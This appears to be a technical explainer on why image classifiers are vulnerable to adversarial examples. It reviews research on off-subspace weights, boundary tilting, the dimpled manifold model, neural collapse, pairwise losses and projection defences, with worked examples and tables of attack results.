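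Even for three neurons the guarantee is weak. If a = 1, the bound on the perturbation's length is about 35 times the output. An input whose 784 coordinates are all about 1 has length 28, so for an output of 1 the bound is greater than the length of the input. The actual perturbation is probably much shorter. To first order, moving one unit in this direction changes the output by about (n/m)√(ℓ/d). With half the neurons active, this is 0.49, whatever the width. For an output of 1, the perturbation would then need a length of about 2, provided few neurons switch on or off along the way.

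Melamed and colleagues compare growth rates to show that such perturbations are small relative to the inputs. The logistic loss hardly changes the weights once outputs are large, so they estimate that the output margin stays below the order of log²(d), while a typical input has length √d. This comparison supports their claim only when d is large. At d = 784, log²(d) is 44 and √d is 28. Leaving constants aside, √d overtakes log²(d) at around d = 5,500, which is more than the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

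### Wider and deeper networks

For networks with more than three neurons, the evidence is experimental. Melamed and colleagues placed seven points on a line through the origin in two dimensions and trained both layers of a two-layer network on them, with biases and a width of 100. They stopped training when the output margin reached 0.3. The decision boundary passed so close to the data that a small step off the line crossed it. A five-layer network of width 100 behaved the same way.

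They also trained networks of widths 400 and 4,000 on 25 points on a plane in three-dimensional space. For the network of width 4,000, the plane was at height 0.5 and did not pass through the origin, so the starting weights were not strictly frozen. The decision boundary still ran close to the data.

On these toy datasets, the effect persists in wider and deeper networks and when all the layers are trained. Each dataset has only one off-subspace direction, so it can't show how the effect grows with ℓ.

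### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the trouble comes from the starting weights, one can make them smaller. When each entry starts with standard deviation β, Melamed and colleagues proved that the off-subspace gradient at x₀ is at most

β√(2nℓ/m),

again with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). The standard start has β = 1/√d, which gives 0.98 in the MNIST example, twice the lower bound. Reducing β to 1/(d√2) makes the starting weights about 40 times smaller and brings the gradient down to at most 1/√d, or 0.036. By the first-order estimate, an output of 1 would then need an off-subspace perturbation of at least 28, as long as the input itself. This is a statement about the gradient at points in the subspace, so it doesn't rule out a shorter perturbation that switches neurons on as it goes.

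The other remedy is weight decay, which adds ½λ‖w‖² to the loss so that training favours small weights. Each step of size η then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ before adding the usual update. Along off-subspace directions there is no usual update, so after T steps the starting weights have shrunk by a factor of

(1 − ηλ)^T.

Weights inside the subspace shrink too, but the training data keep restoring them.

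Weight decay can take a long time to shrink the off-subspace weights. In one toy experiment, Melamed and colleagues used a learning rate of η = 0.02 and a decay coefficient of λ = 0.005, which shrinks these weights by 0.01% per step. At that rate, they halve after about 6,900 steps and become 40 times smaller after about 37,000. Most of the vulnerability to adversarial examples would remain after a short training run with weak decay.

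On the toy datasets, both remedies moved the boundary much farther from the data in the off-subspace direction. In the width-400 and five-layer experiments, dividing the default starting weights by three or using weight decay made the boundary almost perpendicular to the data subspace, which is close to ideal.

Two larger experiments used three-layer networks with 784 inputs. One used random points on a 28-dimensional sphere as data, and the other used MNIST images projected onto their first 32 principal components. Melamed and colleagues divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors, trained the networks, and attacked 200 random points with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient. They ran each attack without restriction, within the data subspace only, and within the off-subspace directions only.

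Smaller starting weights meant that unrestricted and off-subspace attacks needed longer perturbations, but made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace. So this remedy, like projecting every input onto the subspace, addresses only the vulnerability from directions the data do not use.

The MNIST experiment also tested the theory under favourable conditions. Projecting the images onto 32 components removes much of their variance and makes the data lie exactly in a linear subspace.

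### Directions in which the data vary slightly

Most directions that PCA would discard still hold a little variance, so gradient descent can change the weights along them, but only slowly. For a linear classifier trained with squared error on centred data, the contribution of the initial weight along a principal component decays at a rate proportional to the variance along that component. If one component has a thousandth of the variance of another, this decay takes a thousand times as long, and the weight barely changes in an ordinary training run.

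A boundary can also tilt along low-variance directions without random starting weights. Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that tilting a linear boundary along such a direction barely reduces accuracy. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 along one direction and 0.000001 along another. If the angle between the weight vector and the first direction increases from 9° to 81°, the predicted class changes for only 0.2% of points, but the boundary moves about six times closer to a typical point.

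They attribute this large tilt to overfitting. They trained soft-margin linear SVMs, which tolerate some errors in return for smaller weights, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. They measured tilt as the angle between the SVM's weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. With strong regularisation (a heavy penalty on large weights), the angle was about 4°. With weak regularisation, it was about 83°, the training error approached zero, and the test error was higher than at an intermediate setting. The extra weight had gone to low-variance components, which let the SVM fit the last few difficult training images.

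About 145 of the 784 directions in this dataset had no variance. The SVM never tilted along them, because doing so would lengthen w without improving the fit. A network trained by gradient descent would keep its random starting weights along these directions, so the unchanged weights lie along different directions from those affected by overfitting.

Another experiment by Tanay and Griffin suggests that extra input dimensions do not by themselves make a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, with a little noise added at both sizes. This multiplied the input dimension by 51 without adding real content. The perturbation needed to fool the SVM on 99% of test digits grew in length from 4.6 to 31, but the images, as vectors, also became about seven times longer, so the perturbation's relative size hardly changed.

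Their work also casts doubt on the margin as a measure of robustness. They made two classes of 100 × 100 images whose right halves were black in one class and white in the other, then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A hard-margin SVM separated all the training images, including the noise, by turning its weights about 87° away from the line between the class means. This put ordinary images so close to the boundary that barely visible changes moved them across it. The classifier had the best margin γ, but maximising the margin for a few noise images left the average image vulnerable to small changes. A soft-margin SVM misclassified some of the noise images, and its weights turned by only 3°.

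Regularisation controls the tilt only if it applies to the original pixels. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled every principal component of the digits to have the same variance, the tilt reached 90° even though they had tuned the regularisation for accuracy. The classifier got 98.5% of test digits right, but a perturbation of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling amplified it.

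All of this concerns linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin offered the extension to deep networks as a hypothesis, partly because the perturbations that fool overfitted linear classifiers look like the high-frequency noise that fools networks. Three years later, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) took up the idea and proposed that adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, removes the tilt along low-variance directions. That would explain why adversarial examples for such networks lie closer to the set of natural images, but it remains a conjecture.

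### Curved data

Images more plausibly lie near a curved surface, or manifold, than in a flat subspace, and curvature undermines the argument about frozen weights. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but spans a plane. A direction that points off the circle at one point runs along it at another, so for every direction in the plane, training inputs somewhere on the circle will change the weights in that direction. Melamed and colleagues describe the curved case as an open problem.

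Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed an account of adversarial examples based mainly on experiments. They argue that in the first phase of training, the decision boundary moves quickly towards the image manifold until the two nearly coincide. In the second, the boundary slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Every image would then have the boundary just above or below it, in a direction that leaves the manifold.

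They could observe both phases directly in two and three dimensions. They also tracked the average distance from test images to the decision boundary for a ResNet50, a deep convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. The distance fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. It was already quite small at the start, as they acknowledge, so it had less room to fall in the first phase than in the toy examples.

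To test the model on real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs it. They then ran PGD attacks with and without requiring each step to stay along the approximate manifold. The table also gives the average ratio of an unrestricted perturbation's length to the length of its part along the manifold, and the ratio expected for a random vector.

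| Dataset | Length of on-manifold attack relative to unrestricted attack | Measured ratio | Ratio for a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

An attacker restricted to the manifold therefore needs a perturbation about four to six times as long. This supports the claim that leaving the manifold makes attacks much easier, but gives less support to the claim that networks develop especially steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the perturbations are about as perpendicular to the manifold as random vectors are, and on MNIST they are clearly less perpendicular than random vectors.

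The first two columns of numbers also measure nearly the same thing. If the network is roughly linear near the image, restricting an attack to the manifold lengthens it by the ratio in the second column. As further evidence, Shamir and colleagues report that the on-manifold part of a perturbation accounts for only 8%, 4% and 2% of its effect in the three datasets. Under the same linear assumption, this share would be one over the square of the ratio, which is 7%, 3% and 3%. All three measurements fit a simpler description, in which the gradient is spread fairly evenly over all directions and most directions happen to leave the manifold.

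The approximate manifold is also far from the images. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, while an unrestricted adversarial perturbation has a length of about 0.3. The squared error they report separately implies a distance closer to 0.55, which is still longer than the perturbation. When real images lie that far from the approximate manifold, it is hard to be sure that a change of 0.3 moves an image off the true manifold.

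Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another with a different design and a different random start. This well-known finding is hard to explain with any account based on directions the data don't use. If the examples worked by exploiting starting weights that training never changed, they should rarely transfer. With 752 off-subspace directions, a perturbation aimed at one network's starting weights would typically change the output of an independently started network only about 1/27 as much. Shamir and colleagues call transfer between networks the main open problem for their own model.

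The other finding comes from an experiment that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. They changed each training image so that a first network assigned it to a wrong class, then trained a second network on the changed images with those wrong labels. The second network labelled a significant share of ordinary test images correctly. This could not happen in the flat, linear case. Suppose a positive point is moved from (1, 0) to (1, −0.2) and labelled negative, while a negative point is moved from (−1, 0) to (−1, 0.2) and labelled positive. Gradient descent from zero then gives weights proportional to (−1, 0.2), which misclassify both original points. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help to predict the class, though people do not notice them.

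Shamir and colleagues suggest instead that the second network's boundary first follows the shifted images and then bends halfway back, ending up close to the first network's boundary. They support this with a diagram, not a measurement, and say that both explanations could be right.

### Inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class

If training leaves a network's behaviour undetermined along most directions, the network should confidently classify a great many inputs that look nothing like the class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how many directions such inputs span. They started from images of random noise and changed each one step by step until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. They then computed the participation ratio of the resulting images,

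(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal component. If all the variances are equal, the ratio is the number of dimensions. Directions with little variance hardly count: for variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is 1.2.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network that correctly labelled 95% of ordinary test images, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. A second method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network's inputs and about 20 for natural images.

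Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on 18 networks that differed in robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under a strong set of attacks (here with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255). Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, but even the most robust networks had ratios of about 250, far above that of natural images. In those networks, samples from the classes with the lowest ratios were sometimes recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, whereas most other samples looked like noise.

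The figure of 3,060 is almost the same as pure noise would give. A million images of independent random pixels would have a participation ratio of about 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or 3,063. For the standard network, the result therefore mostly shows that nearly any noise image is a short step from an input that the network confidently assigns to the class. It doesn't show the shape of the whole set of such inputs.

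It also affects how to interpret the correlation. If a network resists small changes, the search has to move farther from the noise it started in, which can lower the participation ratio. Salvatore and colleagues found that the search travelled farther in networks with lower ratios. They treat this as a second confirmed prediction, but the two results may partly reflect the same fact.

Their argument that high dimension causes vulnerability comes from a simplified model in which the inputs for a class form a randomly placed ellipsoid. In that model, the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072. In real networks they observed a correlation between dimension and robustness, but did not lower the dimension to test whether robustness improved. One of the 18 networks was fairly robust without a low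 dimension, with a robust accuracy of 43% and participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016 depending on the class.

All 18 networks classify the same CIFAR-10 photographs, yet their robust accuracies range from 0% to more than 70%. The low dimension of the training data can't account for this difference, which has to come from the networks' design and training.

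## Low-rank features inside networks and a loss built on differences

The last layer of a network is a linear classifier that computes w·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers produce from the input x. Nar and colleagues therefore also applied their margin theorem to the features. They argued that training confines the features to very few dimensions, and they proposed a new loss to enlarge the margin. Their network resisted the attacks they tried, but stronger attacks on networks trained with similar losses have since removed most of the benefit.

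### Features on a single line

Proposition 1 of Nar and colleagues concerns a network whose second-to-last layer is linear, so φ(x) = W h(x), where h(x) is the output of all the layers before it. If W starts at zero and the last layer has no bias, the features have rank at most 1 however long gradient descent runs, so every φ(x) is a multiple of one fixed vector.

The proof follows W and w through each step. Let v be the sum of yᵢh(xᵢ)/(1 + e^(qᵢ)) over the training points, where qᵢ is the output on point i multiplied by its label. One step of gradient descent is

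W ← W + η w vᵀ, w ← w + η W v.

Because W starts at zero, the first step leaves w unchanged and makes every column of W a multiple of w. Later steps add only combinations of those columns to w, so both w and W h(x) remain multiples of the initial w. This holds for any h, including a stack of convolutional layers.

Few real networks meet these conditions. A single linear layer can compute anything that two in a row can, so designers normally put a ReLU between them, and W normally starts from random values. Nar and colleagues also sketch an argument that covers random starting values when h ends in a function such as tanh, which squashes its input into a fixed range. They argue that after long enough training, all the rows of W grow in the same direction and the features approach rank 1.

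Even where the proposition holds, it doesn't imply a poor margin. Multiples of one vector lie on a line through the origin, so the offset distance D is zero and Theorem 1 adds nothing. The proposition also assumes nothing about the inputs, so low-rank features aren't evidence of low-dimensional data. The features would have rank 1 even if the training images spanned the whole input space.

### Feature rank and the number of classes

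Nar and colleagues also measured the features of a more ordinary network, a four-layer convolutional network with ReLUs and standard random initialisation, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. The 84 features in its second-to-last layer had rank 2 when it was trained using gradient descent with momentum. With Adam, or with batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread over a batch of images), the first 20 principal components held almost all the variance.

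A year later, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described a pattern that makes rank 2 unsurprising. When training continues after a network labels every training image correctly, the features of each class shrink towards their class mean. Once the overall mean is subtracted, the class means approach equal lengths and point as far apart as possible, with equal angles between them. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), so two classes end up opposite each other and three end up 120° apart. The last layer's weights line up with these centred means, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

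In a fully collapsed network, all the features of a class are the same point. With K classes, the features therefore have rank at most K, however many dimensions the images occupy.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay. The proof makes the strict assumptions that the starting weights are very small and that any two inputs have a positive inner product if they share a class and a negative one if they don't. Each class's features then collapse onto a single direction, though their lengths may differ, and the directions of different classes are perpendicular. For two classes this gives rank 2, the same rank that Nar and colleagues found in their deeper network.

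The directions are perpendicular, not opposite, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Two lists of non-negative numbers can't have a negative inner product, so the angle between them is at most 90°. Non-negative features also can't average to zero unless they are all zero. Centring them by subtracting the overall mean turns the means (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which restores the pattern that Papyan and colleagues described.

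Without ReLUs, whether the class means are centred depends on how strongly the bias is penalised. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) analyses a simplified model that treats the features as free variables and trains them with squared error and penalties on large values. The target for each image is 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, so the targets average 1/K. If the penalty on the bias is small, the bias supplies this average and the class means are centred. As the penalty grows, the features must supply it instead, and the class means gradually become perpendicular. Penalising the bias has a similar effect in the linear classifiers above, where it shifts weight off the data subspace.

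When two classes with uncentred features each collapse to a point, the line through the two points misses the origin, as Theorem 1 requires. The bias effect also requires the best boundary to cross that line away from the line's nearest point to the origin. If the two class means are equally long, the nearest point is the midpoint between them, which is where the best boundary crosses, so cross-entropy training of the last layer finds the best boundary. In the model of Massion and colleagues, balanced classes always have means of equal length.

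The margin can be poor when the class means have unequal lengths. With means at (10, 0) and (0, 1), the last layer's boundary approaches a distance of 1.89 from the nearer mean, whereas the best possible distance is 5.02. Low rank therefore doesn't produce a poor margin among the features unless the classes also lie at quite different distances from the origin.

Another recent result concerns a network's weights instead of its features. In *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) reduced MNIST images to 20 principal components, surrounded them with patches of noise, and trained a two-layer convolutional network on them. As they increased the noise, the rank of the data rose sharply, but the rank of the first-layer filters stayed near 20, the dimension they had imposed on the clean images. Their proof requires small starting weights,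 as one would expect if training leaves the starting values in place along unused directions.

### From a feature margin to an input margin

Papyan and colleagues reported that networks tended to become more robust to adversarial examples as their features collapsed. If low-rank features caused adversarial examples, we would expect the networks to become less robust.

Later experiments support neither view. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until their features collapsed. Standard attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could reduce their accuracy to 0%. When an attack targeted a particular wrong class, the features of the changed image jumped almost exactly to the direction of that class's mean. Adversarially trained networks collapsed too, with the features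 of ordinary and attacked images gathering around the same class means. TRADES, another method of robust training, produced much less collapse although it fitted the training data equally well. Collapsed networks can therefore be robust or fragile, and robust networks don't always collapse strongly.

A barely visible change to the image moved its features from one class mean to another, even though the means were far apart. The fragility therefore comes from the layers between the image and those features, which must amplify small changes enormously.

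The Lipschitz constant of φ measures the greatest possible stretch. It is the smallest number L for which

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. If a training point's features lie at distance m from the last layer's boundary, the point itself lies at least m/L from the decision boundary in input space. When L is large, a large feature margin guarantees very little.

For example, suppose the input is a single number, with a negative training point at −1 and a positive one at 1. Let φ(x) be −1 up to x = 0.98, rise in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, and stay there. The training points then have features −1 and 1, and a boundary at zero gives the best possible feature margin, 1. But φ reaches zero at x = 0.99, which is 0.01 from the positive point. Since L is 100, the guaranteed distance m/L is also 0.01, so the guarantee is exact.

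A small feature margin can be just as misleading. If φ(x) = x/100, the inputs −1 and 1 have features −0.01 and 0.01, so the feature margin is 0.01 even though each input is 1 away from the boundary. Nar and colleagues concluded from their rank measurements that small changes to the features could easily flip the prediction. Even if that is true, an attacker changes the image rather than the features, and how much the image must change depends on φ.

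Su and colleagues also examined the stretching in each layer by assigning attacked images to the class with the nearest mean. In early layers, this correctly classified a significant share of the images that fooled the full network, but in later layers it no longer did. The effect of the perturbation therefore seems to grow as it passes through the network.

### Training on differences

To improve the margin, Nar and colleagues proposed differential training, which applies the loss to differences between points of opposite classes. They began with linear classifiers. For the points (11, 1) and (9, 1), the best direction for w is the difference between them, (2, 0), but gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss soon moves w in other directions. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the first step gives w = (0.1, 0), so the outputs are 1.1 and 0.9. The first point is now on the correct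 side and pulls weakly, with strength 0.25, while the second is on the wrong side and pushes with strength 0.71. The next step moves w in the direction

0.25 × (11, 1) − 0.71 × (9, 1) ≈ (−3.65, −0.46),

which has a vertical part, although the two points have the same height.

Differential training with positive points xᵢ and negative points zⱼ minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ log(1 + e^(−w·(xᵢ − zⱼ))).

Any coordinate that all the points share cancels in the difference, and so does the bias. In the example, every step now moves w along (1, 0).

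The theorem of Soudry and colleagues shows why this gives the best margin. If one treats the differences as the data, all with the label +1, gradient descent approaches the direction that solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to w·(xᵢ − zⱼ) ≥ 1 for every i and j.

With a suitable bias, the SVM's constraints amount to requiring every such difference to be at least 2, so the two problems' solutions differ only by a factor of two in length. After training, we set the bias so that the boundary lies halfway between the lowest positive value of w·x and the highest negative one. For (11, 1) and (9, 1), this gives the line x₁ = 10 and a margin of 1, instead of 0.20.

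This removes the bias effect, but any off-subspace weight that w has at the start remains.

The number of pairs can also be very large. Two classes with 5,000 images each form 25 million pairs, but Nar and colleagues found that a few per cent of the pairs were enough for good test accuracy. They also proved that if the gap between two classes is at least five times the width of the wider class, one step on one pair finds a direction that separates the two classes.

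The natural way to extend the loss to a network is to replace x with φ(x). Nar and colleagues tried this and found it did not give a large margin in input space. The network can reduce the loss by stretching φ, and nothing in the loss keeps the Lipschitz constant of φ small.

They therefore switched to a squared loss,

Σᵢ Σⱼ (w·φ(xᵢ) − w·φ(zⱼ) − 1)²,

which penalises a difference in output for being above 1 as well as for being below it. On a two-dimensional toy problem, a network with one hidden layer had a large margin after training with this loss and an extremely small one after training with cross-entropy.

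Nar and colleagues offer only a partial explanation, based on the step size. Gradient descent with step size η can settle at a minimum only if the curvature of the loss there is at most 2/η. With squared error, large weights usually mean high curvature, so gradient descent can't settle on them. With cross-entropy, the curvature shrinks as the outputs grow, so the weights can keep growing.

This explanation is weakest for low-dimensional data. In their follow-up, Nar and Sastry bounded the Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network in this way. Their argument limits the length of each neuron's output weights to √(2/(ηλ)), where λ measures how strongly the training inputs that activate the neuron extend in the direction where they extend least. If those inputs have no component in some direction, λ is zero and the argument gives no limit.

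The pairwise loss is also close to ordinary squared error. Write f for the outputs on positive points and g for the outputs on negative ones. Averaged over all pairs, the loss equals

Var(f) + Var(g) + (mean f − mean g − 1)².

Ordinary squared error gives the same expression, but with half the weight on the last term, if the targets are ½ and −½, the classes are weighted equally and the bias is optimal. So the squared form of the loss may account for more of any benefit than the pairing does. Nar and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. They also conceded that poor margins are not specific to cross-entropy and that other well-known losses would probably fail too.

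### Planes against horses

In the main experiment, Nar and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 images of planes and horses, once with cross-entropy and once with the squared pairwise loss. Both versions labelled every training image correctly. On test images, the version trained with the pairwise loss reached 94.65% accuracy and the cross-entropy version 93.65%, a difference of 20 images out of 2,000, which could be due to chance.

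They then attacked both networks with PGD and plotted accuracy against the size of the perturbation. PGD fooled the cross-entropy network with small changes, but needed large changes to fool the other network on most images. The other network's accuracy under attack was almost the same on training and test images. A second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, gave a similar result on the test images.

The result on test images is hard to reconcile with Nar and Sastry's later finding that ordinary squared error left the boundary close to unseen planes and horses. The two losses are so similar that one would not expect the pairing alone to make such a difference. The experiment also covered only two classes and one small network, and it used standard attacks of the time rather than attacks designed for this loss.

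### Stronger attacks on similar losses

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the plane-and-horse experiment. In the closest test, Hou, Xu and colleagues (*AdAUC*, 2022) trained a larger network with the same squared loss on pairwise differences, using two-class versions of standard datasets with about nine negative images for every positive one. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a random positive image gets a higher output than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

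On CIFAR-10, the pairwise loss reached an AUC of 0.79 without an attack, compared with 0.73 for cross-entropy, but both fell below 0.01 under a 20-step PGD attack. On MNIST, the pairwise loss did help against AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks. Its AUC was 0.40, which is still worse than guessing, compared with 0.0003 for cross-entropy.

In *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary squared error with cross-entropy on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They also proved that squared error keeps the decision boundary at least a fixed distance from separable data, but only for extremely wide two-layer networks. The table gives test accuracy for two deep convolutional networks with an ℓ∞ attack budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

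| Network | Training loss | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 95.2% | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Squared error | 95.0% | 30.5% | 4.1% |
| Wide ResNet | Cross-entropy | 93.9% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Wide ResNet | Squared error | 95.0% | 37.5% | 5.4% |

Under PGD alone, squared error looks much more robust, but AutoAttack removes most of the difference, and with a budget of 8/255 it reduced the accuracy of every one of these networks to 0%. Hu and colleagues point out that an attack that maximises squared error can mislead, because it may only push the correct output further above its target, which raises the loss without changing the label. Their PGD attack avoided this problem by maximising cross-entropy, but its results were still far too optimistic, and the PGD results of Nar and colleagues may be too.

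Changing the loss from cross-entropy to squared error did help a little when Hu and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, though nearly all of the robustness came from the adversarial training. With seven attack steps per training update, ResNet-18 kept 44.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with squared error and 41.9% with cross-entropy.

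## What a projection changes and what it leaves to the attacker

A projection defence changes the input instead of the loss. The defended classifier is f(Px), where f is the classifier and P projects the input x onto a chosen k-dimensional linear subspace.

### Attacks measured by Euclidean length

An attacker who adds δ to x changes the classifier's input from Px to Px + Pδ, so only Pδ has any effect. By Pythagoras,

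‖δ‖² = ‖Pδ‖² + ‖δ − Pδ‖².

The attacker can therefore drop the off-subspace part of any successful perturbation and get a shorter one that works equally well. The shortest ℓ2 attack on f(Px) lies inside the subspace. (The exception is when x + Pδ has pixel values outside the allowed range. The attacker may then need a longer perturbation.)

If x already lies in the subspace, the projection does not change its predicted class. Its distance to the boundary becomes its distance to the nearest point of the original boundary within the subspace. The defence removes off-subspace attacks entirely, whether they come from leftover starting weights or from the bias effect, but it does not help if the boundary is close to the data within the subspace.

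For a linear classifier w·x whose boundary passes through the origin, w·Px equals (Pw)·x because P is symmetric. The defended classifier is therefore linear too, with weights Pw. For an x in the subspace the output is the same as before, so the ℓ2 distance rises from |w·x|/‖w‖ to |w·x|/‖Pw‖. The gain is

‖w‖ / ‖Pw‖,

which is never below 1. With the weights (0.1, 1) and the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), projecting onto the horizontal axis gives Pw = (0.1, 0). The gain is 1.005/0.1, or about 10, and the margin rises from 0.0995 to 1, the best possible.

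A bias doesn't change this ratio, but data in an affine subspace need an affine projection. For example, cross-entropy training on a positive point (11, 1) and a negative point (9, 1) approaches the boundary x₁ − 5x₂ − 5 = 0. Projecting onto the line x₂ = 1 leaves both points in place and raises the margin from 0.196 to 1. Projecting onto the horizontal axis moves them to (11, 0) and (9, 0), where the outputs are 6 and 4, so the classifier mislabels the negative point even without an attack. PCA with centring avoids this if one adds the mean back after projecting.

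If the weights are spread evenly over all d directions, ‖Pw‖ is √(k/d) times ‖w‖, so we should expect a gain of √(d/k). The table applies this formula to the component counts that Melamed and colleagues measured.

| Dataset | Components kept | Share of variance | ℓ2 gain for evenly spread weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86 | 90% | 3.0 |
| MNIST | 153 | 95% | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 90% | 5.6 |
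| CIFAR-10 | 216 | 95% | 3.8 |

The gain is smaller if training has put more than an even share of the weight inside the subspace, and larger if the weight is concentrated outside it, as it probably was in the overfitted SVMs of Tanay and Griffin.

### Attacks measured by the largest change to a coordinate

The same algebra gives a less reassuring answer under the ℓ∞ measure. The distance to the boundary is then |w·x|/‖w‖₁, so the ℓ∞ gain from projecting is

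‖w‖₁ / ‖Pw‖₁.

A projection never makes w longer, but it can increase the sum of the absolute values of w's entries by spreading one large weight over many coordinates. The gain can then fall below 1, in which case the defence makes the classifier easier to attack.

In an example constructed for this reference, a positive point lies at t(2, 1, 1, 1) and a negative one at −t(2, 1, 1, 1), with t > 0. The classifier takes the sign of the first coordinate, so w = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the output on the positive point is 2t. Both ‖w‖ and ‖w‖₁ are 1, so an attacker needs a perturbation of size 2t to reach the decision boundary, in either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm.

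Now project onto the line through the two points. The weights become

Pw = (2/7)(2, 1, 1, 1),

with a Euclidean length of 2/√7, or 0.756, and a sum of absolute values of 10/7, or 1.43. The ℓ2 perturbation needed rises to 2t/0.756, or about 2.65t, while the ℓ∞ perturbation needed falls to 2t/1.43, or 1.4t. Lowering all four coordinates by 1.4t does reach the boundary: the point becomes t(0.6, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4), which is perpendicular to (2, 1, 1, 1).

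An attacker who doesn't know about the projection would lower only the first coordinate, because the original classifier gives the others no weight. This attack has to lower that coordinate by 3.5t.

| Measure | No projection | Projection, attacker unaware of it | Projection, attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 2t | 3.5t | 2.65t |
| ℓ∞ | 2t | 3.5t | 1.4t |

A semi-white-box test would therefore show a 75% improvement under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but the true results are a 32% improvement under ℓ2 and a 30% loss under ℓ∞.

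The best ℓ∞ attack also leaves the data line. An attacker who stayed on the line would have to lower the first coordinate by 2t. The off-subspace part of the perturbation doesn't affect the output, but it evens out the changes to the coordinates and so reduces the largest one. The Pythagoras argument therefore fails for ℓ∞, because removing the off-subspace part always shortens a perturbation but can increase its largest coordinate.

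Each version of the classifier is the best possible under one measure. The best ℓ2 margin for these two points is √7·t, or about 2.65t. No linear classifier can require an ℓ∞ perturbation above 2t, because moving the point to the origin changes no coordinate by more than 2t.

With d inputs, the lowest possible ℓ∞ gain is 2/(1 + √d), which is 0.67 for four inputs and 0.069 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. In the worst case, then, projecting MNIST images lets an ℓ∞ attack succeed with a perturbation more than 14 times smaller. This worst case requires a classifier that relies on a single pixel. If the weights instead look like independent Gaussian numbers, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8√d‖w‖, and no vector's ℓ1 norm can exceed √d times its ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ gain is then at least about 0.8 times the ℓ2 gain, so a projection with an ℓ2 gain of 3 still helps against ℓ∞ attacks. Guaranteeing an ℓ∞ gain requires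 choosing the subspace with the ℓ∞ norm in mind.

### Three ways to use a projection

The simplest option is to keep a trained classifier unchanged and project its inputs only at test time. This works if the data lie exactly in the subspace. Real images have some content outside it, so the classifier receives slightly altered images it was never trained on, and its accuracy may fall.

The second option is to retrain on projected inputs. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) describe the procedure in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*: use the training data to choose a linear transformation, apply it to the training set, train a new classifier on the result, and transform every later input the same way. They acknowledge that this may look futile because the first layer of a network is itself a linear map and could learn the transformation, but ordinary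 training doesn't optimize for robustness, so it doesn't push the network to learn it.

Their algebra for the SVM shows what the transformation does. Training on Bx, for an invertible matrix B, is equivalent to training on x with the penalty ‖w‖² replaced by ‖(Bᵀ)⁻¹w‖². Suppose B leaves the chosen subspace alone and shrinks the off-subspace directions by a factor s. The penalty becomes

‖Pw‖² + ‖w − Pw‖² / s².

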